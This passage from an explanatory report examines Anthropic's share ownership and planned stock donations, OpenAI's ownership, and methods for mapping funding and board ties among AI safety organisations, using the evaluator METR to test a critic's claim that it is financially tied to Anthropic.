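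The two men's public statements count in their favour, though not decisively. The BBC noted that some people dismiss calls for regulation from within the industry as a way for the largest developers to protect their lead. Tallinn would let companies keep using existing models during a halt, and a sceptic could point out that this would keep Anthropic near the front. But investors have priced Anthropic for rapid growth, and Zinner puts its future spending commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. A halt to training would probably cost its shareholders a great deal, so on balance Tallinn seems to be arguing against his own financial interest.

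### Shares given away

Anthropic's shares are also about to become a source of grants, through three routes that the Associated Press described in November 2026.

The founders' pledge is the largest. Seven holdings of 240 million shares each come to $139 billion at $83 a share, and 80% of that is about $112 billion, the figure in press reports. Kanchwala reports in *Here's How Much Anthropic's Seven Co-Founders Could Each Be Worth* that the pledges are not binding. They also do not commit the money to AI safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that at least one co-founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children.

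Employees can give shares too, and Anthropic matches their gifts with Class N stock. It also works with providers of donor-advised funds, such as Daffy. Many of its 5,300 employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so the returns for 2026 will show little of this giving.

Nonprofits that kept their matched shares would become part-owners of Anthropic, with a stake in its profits but no general vote. An evaluator that kept shares would break Anthropic's own rule against holding equity. Accepting a cash grant from a donor-advised fund that had already sold the stock would not break the rule, even though the money had the same origin.

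Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. At the offer price, that stake would be worth about $55 billion if the 5% is based on shares outstanding, or $75 billion if it also counts shares that people have a right to receive later, as the $1.5 trillion valuation does. A private foundation with $55 billion would have to distribute about $2.8 billion a year, nearly three times what Coefficient Giving gave to all causes in 2025.

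Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the figures Anthropic showed prospective investors included a non-cash expense for its charitable giving. A company that gives away its own stock records the stock's value as this kind of expense. The expense measures what shareholders gave up but doesn't identify who received the stock.

Outsiders' chances of finding the recipients depend on where the shares go:

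| Shares go to | Public filing | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| A private foundation | Form 990-PF | The donor, the gift and every later grant |
| A donor-advised fund | The sponsor's Form 990 | Grants from all accounts together, with no donor |
| A working charity | Its Form 990 | The total value of donated securities, with no donor and usually no company name |
| A 501(c)(4) | Its Form 990 | Grants of more than $5,000 to US organisations, with no donor |
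| An LLC | None | Nothing |

The Public Benefit Fund could be a private foundation, a public charity or a 501(c)(4). Only a private foundation would have to name every grant recipient.

Since 2023, directors and executive officers have had to report gifts of shares on Form 4 within two business days. Before that, they could wait until after the end of the year. The form shows the date and the number of shares but need not name the recipient, though some filers do so in a footnote. If Dario Amodei gave ten million shares to a foundation in June 2027, the gift would be public within days, the foundation's return would probably confirm it in 2028, and the grants it paid for might not appear until 2029 or later.

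A gift to a donor-advised fund would break that trail at the second step. Readers would know that an Anthropic founder had given away stock worth $830 million at the offer price, but might never learn which safety groups received any of it.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's owners are still about as hard to identify as Anthropic's were a year ago. According to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted an S-1 but had not decided when to list, and warned that listing might take a while. In late October, a listing was still only a possibility.

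The OpenAI Foundation is the best-documented shareholder because it publishes accounts and its shares make up nearly all its wealth. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it put Microsoft's stake at roughly 27% and the foundation's at 26%, with employees and other investors holding the remaining 47% or so. Later funding rounds will have changed all three figures. Public information on individuals' holdings is fragmentary. For example, the nonprofit's 2024 return lists three unnamed people who had profits interests in a related organisation.

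If OpenAI goes ahead, it must publish the S-1 and every confidential draft at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors. The ownership table would show what Sam Altman and the other directors hold. Comparing the drafts could be just as informative, because it would show whether OpenAI changed its account of who controls the company during the SEC's review. Early investors who are not selling, have no board seat and own less than 5% of a class of voting shares would remain as hard to find as Tallinn is at Anthropic.

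## Joining the records into one network

No single record shows the links between Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares and the groups that test Anthropic's models. Shareholdings, grants and board memberships appear in different sources, so a map has to join them. This requires deciding whether entries in different sources refer to the same person, organisation or grant, which statisticians call record linkage.

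The evaluator METR is a useful test case because it has changed its name and its legal form. It began as ARC Evals, a project inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems act in line with human interests.

### Matching the entries

A workable procedure has six steps:

1. Keep every source row unchanged, with the date of the download, and put corrections in separate columns. Anyone can then undo a bad match.
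2. Match organisations and people by official number wherever both sources have one.
3. List every name an organisation has used, with dates, and compare the remaining entries with that list.
4. Match people by name and at least one other detail, such as a job title or month of birth.
5. Give each tie a start and an end, or the narrowest range of dates the records support.
6. Check by hand every match that creates a new link between two organisations.

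Official numbers are the safest basis for a match, but no single one appears in every source. US tax returns use EINs, Companies House uses company numbers, and publication databases use ORCIDs and ROR entries. Whoever builds the map has to make a table showing which numbers belong to the same organization.

An EIN also stays with the legal body when a team leaves it. ARC's is 86-3605182, and Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, a page that compiles tax data, gives METR's as 99-1219864. A grant for ARC Evals in 2022 would carry ARC's number, though the team that spent it now works at METR. Matching by city doesn't distinguish the two organisations, since both file from Covina, California. It is best to keep them as separate organisations and record that METR grew out of ARC. A simple change of name, such as Open Philanthropy's to Coefficient Giving, needs only a second name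 on the same entry.

People are harder to match than organisations. Civic Intelligence's *Ben West* lists 16 organisations whose US tax returns include that name, among them METR, Effective Ventures Foundation USA, a hospital, a public library and a youth hockey association. The site warns that it matches by name only and may have combined different people. A program that treated them all as one person would link every pair of organisations, creating 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 ties. Perhaps one is real, the tie between Effective Ventures Foundation USA and METR. A Ben West worked full time at the first in 2023 and at the second in 2024, and a move between two small organisations in the same field is quite plausible.

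The risk of a false match depends on how many names are being compared. Suppose two unrelated people have a 1 in 50,000 chance of sharing a name. Comparing twelve names at METR with twelve at another safety group gives 144 pairs, so we would expect 144 / 50,000, or about 0.003, accidental matches. Comparing METR's twelve names with a million nonprofit officers gives 12 million pairs and about 240 accidental matches. Civic Intelligence's *Tao Lin* is more convincing than a match from that larger comparison because it finds the name at only two organisations, Redwood Research in 2022 and METR in 2024, with almost the same technical job title at both. Some names are far more common than 1 in 50,000, so it is still worth looking for a biography that confirms the match.

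Dating each role distinguishes past roles from present ones. Lucido Data's *Alignment Research Center*, which summarises ARC's 2023 return, lists Elizabeth Barnes, Hannes Hjalmar Wijk and Kyle Scott. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* lists all three at METR in 2024. One event, METR's separation from ARC, explains all three links, but an undated map would make them look like a close, continuing relationship between the two organisations.

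Policies also need dates, because an old statement may describe ties that an organization no longer permits. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, Barnes wrote that METR was open to donations from individual lab employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. By November 2026, METR stated on its website that it could not accept gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, or gifts made at their direction.

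### One grant, three records

Double counting often begins when everyone involved reports the same money. Cause IQ records a $1.5 million grant from Effective Ventures Foundation USA to ARC. Suppose, for illustration, that a private foundation had supplied this money:

| Record | What it would show | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| The foundation's Form 990-PF | A grant to Effective Ventures Foundation USA | $1.5 million |
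| Effective Ventures Foundation USA's Form 990 | A grant to ARC | $1.5 million |
| ARC's Form 990 | Contributions received, with no donor named | $1.5 million |

Adding the rows gives $4.5 million, three times the real sum. If an adviser had recommended the grant and put it on its own grant list, the total would reach $6 million. The map should have two ties, one from the foundation to the intermediary and one from the intermediary to ARC, but only the first is new money. ARC's revenue is a useful check on the other two records. Amounts won't always match this neatly, because an intermediary may keep a fee or pay the money out over two years.

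Kindora's *Alignment Research Center* lists a grant of $4,553,935 from ARC to METR for a "program spin-off". METR reported $13,603,035 in contributions for 2024, so a third of that was money ARC passed on when the two separated, and the other $9.05 million came from elsewhere. Adding METR's 2024 contributions to ARC's 2023 revenue of $10 million would probably count much of the $4.55 million twice.

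People can be double-counted too. In spring 2026 MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, paid a contractor to find every organisation in the field and estimate its staff and annual spending, almost entirely from public information. The contractor noticed one person in senior positions at Lucid Computing, Seldon Labs, Andon Labs and Workshop Labs. This person had funded many safety organisations, and funders like him often took on leadership or advisory roles at the groups they backed. Adding up the four staff lists would count him four times. Staff lists also miss some people, such as the contractor, who worked on the field for weeks but was on no organisation's list.

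Tax returns can help avoid overcounting people who work at several organisations, because they list average weekly hours for the people they name. Someone who works ten hours a week at each of four organisations can be counted as one full-time worker in total. Staff pages rarely list hours, so staff counts for most organisations will still be rough.

The contractor also struggled to decide how much of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative's budget belonged to AI safety. The initiative helps Coefficient Giving administer grants, manages expenses for 26 research groups and pays living stipends to some researchers. Some of its work concerns threats to humanity other than AI. Suppose that in one year it spent $4 million on grants it handled for Coefficient, $4 million on AI research and $2 million on other risks. Its contribution to AI safety spending could be $8 million, or $4 million if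 the recipients' budgets already include the Coefficient grants. Publishing both figures is better than choosing one without explanation.

MATS was expected to publish a formal report on the exercise later in 2026. No report appears to be public as of early December, so outsiders can't yet see how MATS settled these cases.

### How errors spread

Longterm Wiki is a database compiled partly by machine. Its page on FAR.AI's finances summarises ProPublica's page on the charity, which is based on FAR.AI's tax return. The $24.3 million in revenue shown on both sites is therefore a single piece of evidence.

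The database also lists a $30 million grant from Coefficient Giving to Anthropic. Such a grant would be one of the most important ties in the field, so it needs a matching entry on Coefficient's own list before it goes on any map. Moskovitz's documented tie to Anthropic is an investment, not a grant. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and it seems most likely that the database confused the two labs.

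Another entry lists Moskovitz as owning 1.65% of Anthropic. This figure is the midpoint of an estimated range, and the database cites no source for that range, but the two decimal places make it look like a measurement. At the price in Anthropic's public offering, a 1.65% stake would be worth about $18 billion. If a journalist published that sum and another database copied it from the article, the second database could cite a news source for what began as an unsourced estimate.

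Compilers of tax returns add their own errors. Kindora dates ARC's grant to METR to 2025 and cites a Form 990-PF as the source, although its page describes ARC as a public charity. Impala dates the same grant to 2024, which fits the accounts. Grantable's *Alignment Research Center* also has the right year, and shows ARC's total assets falling by half to $3.7 million. Someone who merged Kindora's list with Impala's could count the grant twice, as with the Good Ventures grants to the Center for AI Safety.

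A mislabelled column can hide a tie. ProPublica shows that six people on METR's 2024 tax return received a total of $457,601 from related organisations, including $84,127 for Tao Lin. The related organisation was probably ARC, and the payments suggest that staff moved to METR's payroll some months into the year. Civic Intelligence lists Lin's $84,127 under "benefits", so a map built from that page would not show that another organisation had paid him.

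Impala and ProPublica also appear to differ on METR's board. Impala lists Rajiv Dattani, Emma Abele and Barnes as board members, while ProPublica's list gives only Adam Gleave the title "director". Both could be right, and the tick-box for board membership in the full return would show who was on the board.

### Turning board lists into interlocks

After matching the names, the next step is to put organisations in rows and people in columns. A 1 means that the person sits on that board. Here is an invented example:

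| | Ahmed | Brook | Chen | Diaz | Evans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Institute | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Evaluator | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lab | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If this table is *M*, its transpose, *M*ᵀ, is the same table with the rows and columns swapped. Multiplying *M* by *M*ᵀ gives the number of directors that each pair of organisations shares. For any two organisations, this means multiplying their entries person by person and adding the results. For the Fund and the Institute, the total is (1 × 1) + (1 × 1) + (0 × 1) + (0 × 0) + (0 × 0) = 2.

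| | Fund | Institute | Evaluator | Lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Institute | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Evaluator | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Lab | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The diagonal gives the size of each board, and every other number above zero marks an interlock. The four organisations form a chain from the Fund to the Lab. Multiplying in the other order, *M*ᵀ*M*, gives the number of boards that each pair of people shares.

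If the Institute's return is late and the map omits Chen, the entry for the Institute and the Evaluator falls from 1 to 0. The chain breaks in the middle, leaving only two of the six pairs of organisations connected, where all six were before, and the Fund appears to have no route to the Lab. Omitting Ahmed would do much less damage because Brook also links the Fund and the Institute, so their entry would fall only from 2 to 1.

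The false matches under Ben West's name are so harmful because of the same arithmetic. Missing one director with four seats removes up to six interlocks, while inventing one with sixteen seats adds 120.

The resulting network also records every shared director the same way. Chen might be the Institute's founder and attend the Evaluator's board meetings twice a year, or the reverse. And a path from the Fund to the Lab through three different people doesn't mean anyone at the Fund has ever influenced the Lab.

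### What missing data does to a map

Researchers have tested this problem by taking a network they treat as complete, removing parts of it and measuring it again. Kossinets (2006), in *Effects of missing data in social networks*, used 16,726 physicists and the 22,016 papers that linked them. He removed papers or authors at random and counted an error of up to 10% as tolerable. The table gives the largest share that could go missing before the error passed that limit:

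| Measure | Papers missing | Authors missing | Effect of missing papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of co-authors | 14% | 10% | Too low |
| Size of the largest connected group | 15% | 8% | Too low |
| Average number of steps between people in that group | 40% | 30% | Too high |
| Clustering | 25% | More than 50% | Too high |

Clustering is the chance that two people who share a co-author have also written together. In a map of organisations joined by shared directors, the organisations correspond to Kossinets' authors and the directors to his papers. If the same pattern holds, a map that misses directors will show too few ties but make the remaining organisations look more tightly clustered than they are. This matters when critics cite clustering as evidence of a closed network.

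The percentages may not apply to AI safety. Physicists' papers often repeated earlier collaborations, so many could disappear without removing the only link between two people. But a few large collaborations connected otherwise separate groups, and losing those damaged the network more. In a small field with 40 directors who sit on more than one board, 14% of them is fewer than six people.

Centrality measures estimate how important each organisation is in a network. The simplest is degree, the number of ties an organisation has. Betweenness counts how often an organisation lies on the shortest path between two others, and is often used to identify brokers. Borgatti, Carley and Krackhardt (2006), in *On the robustness of centrality measures under conditions of imperfect data*, tested such measures on random networks by adding or deleting organisations (nodes) or ties (edges), one kind of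 error at a time. Accuracy fell smoothly as errors increased, in much the same way for each measure. The measures stayed most accurate in dense networks, except when ties were deleted, when they were more accurate in sparse ones.

This suggests that a mapmaker who knows the error rate could put a margin of error around each score. Lucchese's result was less encouraging. When he introduced 15 kinds of fault, including misspelled names and false connections, into six real networks of companies that share directors, degree was far more resistant than betweenness. The networks as a whole stayed very similar, and groups within them barely changed.

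The real board networks are probably the better guide here because they contain more people like Chen, whose single seat joins two parts of the map, than random networks do. An error about such a person can change who looks like a broker. A claim that an organisation has many ties can therefore hold despite a fair amount of bad data, but a claim that it is the vital link between funders and labs requires checking each tie on the path.

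Both tests treat errors as random, but records in AI safety aren't missing at random, since funders don't disclose politically sensitive grants and some donors stay anonymous. A margin of error based on random deletion could therefore be much too small.

### Estimating the ties that two sources miss

The overlap between two lists can suggest how much both miss. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

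Suppose tax returns reveal 60 board ties, organisations' websites reveal 60, and 36 ties appear in both. Together they show 60 + 60 − 36 = 84 different ties. The returns caught 36 of the websites' 60, or 60%. If they caught the same share of all ties, then 60 is 60% of the total:

Estimated total = (60 × 60) / 36 = 100

So both sources would have missed about 16 ties. The method assumes that ties in one source are no more or less likely than others to appear in the second. In practice they are usually more likely to, because large organisations both file full returns and keep good websites.

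The same 60, 60 and 36 can arise from a much larger field:

| | Actual ties | In returns | On websites | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large organisations | 50 | 40 | 40 | 32 |
| Small organisations | 100 | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| Total | 150 | 60 | 60 | 36 |

Each source records 80% of the ties at large organisations and 20% at small ones. The true total is 150, so together the sources have missed 66 ties, not the 16 estimated by pooling the two groups. Estimating the groups separately gives the correct totals of 40 × 40 / 32 = 50 ties at large organisations and 20 × 20 / 4 = 100 at small ones. This works only if the mapmaker knows which differences affect whether a tie is recorded.

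If one source copies the other, as a site that summarises ProPublica does, the two can overlap almost completely, and the estimate of missing ties will be close to zero even if many are missing. Sources that cover different things cause the opposite error. A list of mostly American directors and a list of mostly British ones will overlap very little, so the estimate will include many ties that may not exist.

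Missed matches also inflate the estimate. If spelling differences hid 6 of the 36 shared ties, the overlap would be 30 and the estimated total would rise to 120. This kind of calculation can't account for donors who never appear in any public source, because they have no chance of appearing in either list.

### METR, source by source

The critic Bass (2026) posted what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances. He argued that Moskovitz had put his Anthropic stock into the Good Ventures Foundation, that the foundation was the "overwhelming funder" of a network that includes METR, and that METR was therefore on "Anthropic's payroll". Tracing METR through the records is a good way to test this argument.

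METR's 2024 return is the first for the separate charity, so its surplus for the year equals its net assets, at $5,404,631. Impala lists three grants to METR from funders' returns for that year, made by ARC, Founders Pledge and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. It lists ARC's grant as the largest and the median as $184,000, so the other two totalled at most about $370,000. Funders' returns in Impala's database account for at most about 4% of the $9.05 million that METR received from sources other than ARC.

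METR names many more donors on its website. It credits its first institution-sized funding to the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED, and thanks foundations such as Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts. Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving is on the list, but it ends with "many others" and includes pooled funds whose donors METR doesn't name.

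The clearest financial link to Moskovitz is older. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Center* lists two general support grants to ARC, one of $1.25 million in November 2022 and another of $265,000. ARC Evals was part of ARC by the end of 2022, but the grants were for general support, so they don't show how much of the money paid for evaluations.

METR appears as both a buyer and a recipient. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists METR as a client in 2025, for help building a software engineering benchmark.

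| Tie | Source | Date | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC transferred $4,553,935 to METR | Kindora; Impala | 2024 | High |
| Barnes, Wijk and Scott moved from ARC to METR | Lucido Data; ProPublica | 2023 to 2024 | High |
| Open Philanthropy gave ARC $1.25 million | Open Philanthropy | November 2022 | High for ARC, low for METR's share |
| Founders Pledge and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation made grants to METR | Impala | 2024 | High for the payers; original donors unknown |
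| The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $548,000, mostly as a matching pledge | The fund's own table | 2025 | High for the recommendation; full payment unconfirmed |
| Schmidt Sciences, Packard, Pew and others gave money | METR | Gifts undated; listed in November 2026 | High; no amounts |
| Gleave was a director of METR and chief executive of FAR.AI | ProPublica; Longterm Wiki | 2024 | High for the roles, medium for an interlock |
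| Ben West moved from Effective Ventures Foundation USA | Civic Intelligence | 2023 to 2024 | Medium; matched by name and career |
| Tao Lin moved from Redwood Research | Civic Intelligence | 2022 to 2024 | Medium; matched by name and job title |
| METR paid Epoch AI for work on a benchmark | Epoch AI | 2025 | High; no amount |
| The European AI Office paid METR for technical assistance | METR | Listed in November 2026 | High; a small part of income |
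| AI companies gave METR model access and free tokens | METR | Listed in November 2026 | High; value unknown |

Gleave's roles form an interlock in the strict sense only if he also sits on FAR.AI's board. As chief executive he probably does, but the title doesn't guarantee it. Share filings add no direct ties, since METR is a charity with no shareholders. Publication databases could add ties through joint papers, but some may list METR's authors without naming METR as their employer.

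Bass's claim about the payroll fails on this evidence. METR states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and no record here shows a payment from Anthropic. His claim about Good Ventures is harder to rule out, because the foundation's money could have reached METR through a pooled fund or a donor-advised fund, and Moskovitz's spokesman has declined to name the nonprofit that holds the Anthropic shares. Even so, the foundation's share would shrink at each step. If Good Ventures supplied 30% of a pooled fund that supplied 10% of METR's income, the foundation would account for 3% of METR's income.

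Uncertainty also builds up along a chain. If three links each have an 80% chance of being right, and their errors are unrelated, the whole chain has only a 51% chance of being right. Bass presents his chain as though every link were certain.

The free tokens tie METR to Anthropic more directly than anything in Bass's chain. METR calls them "significant" and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so losing them could hurt its work. They would not appear in a funder's grant list, and METR doesn't estimate their value. An annual value for each company's tokens would let readers compare that support with METR's cash income.
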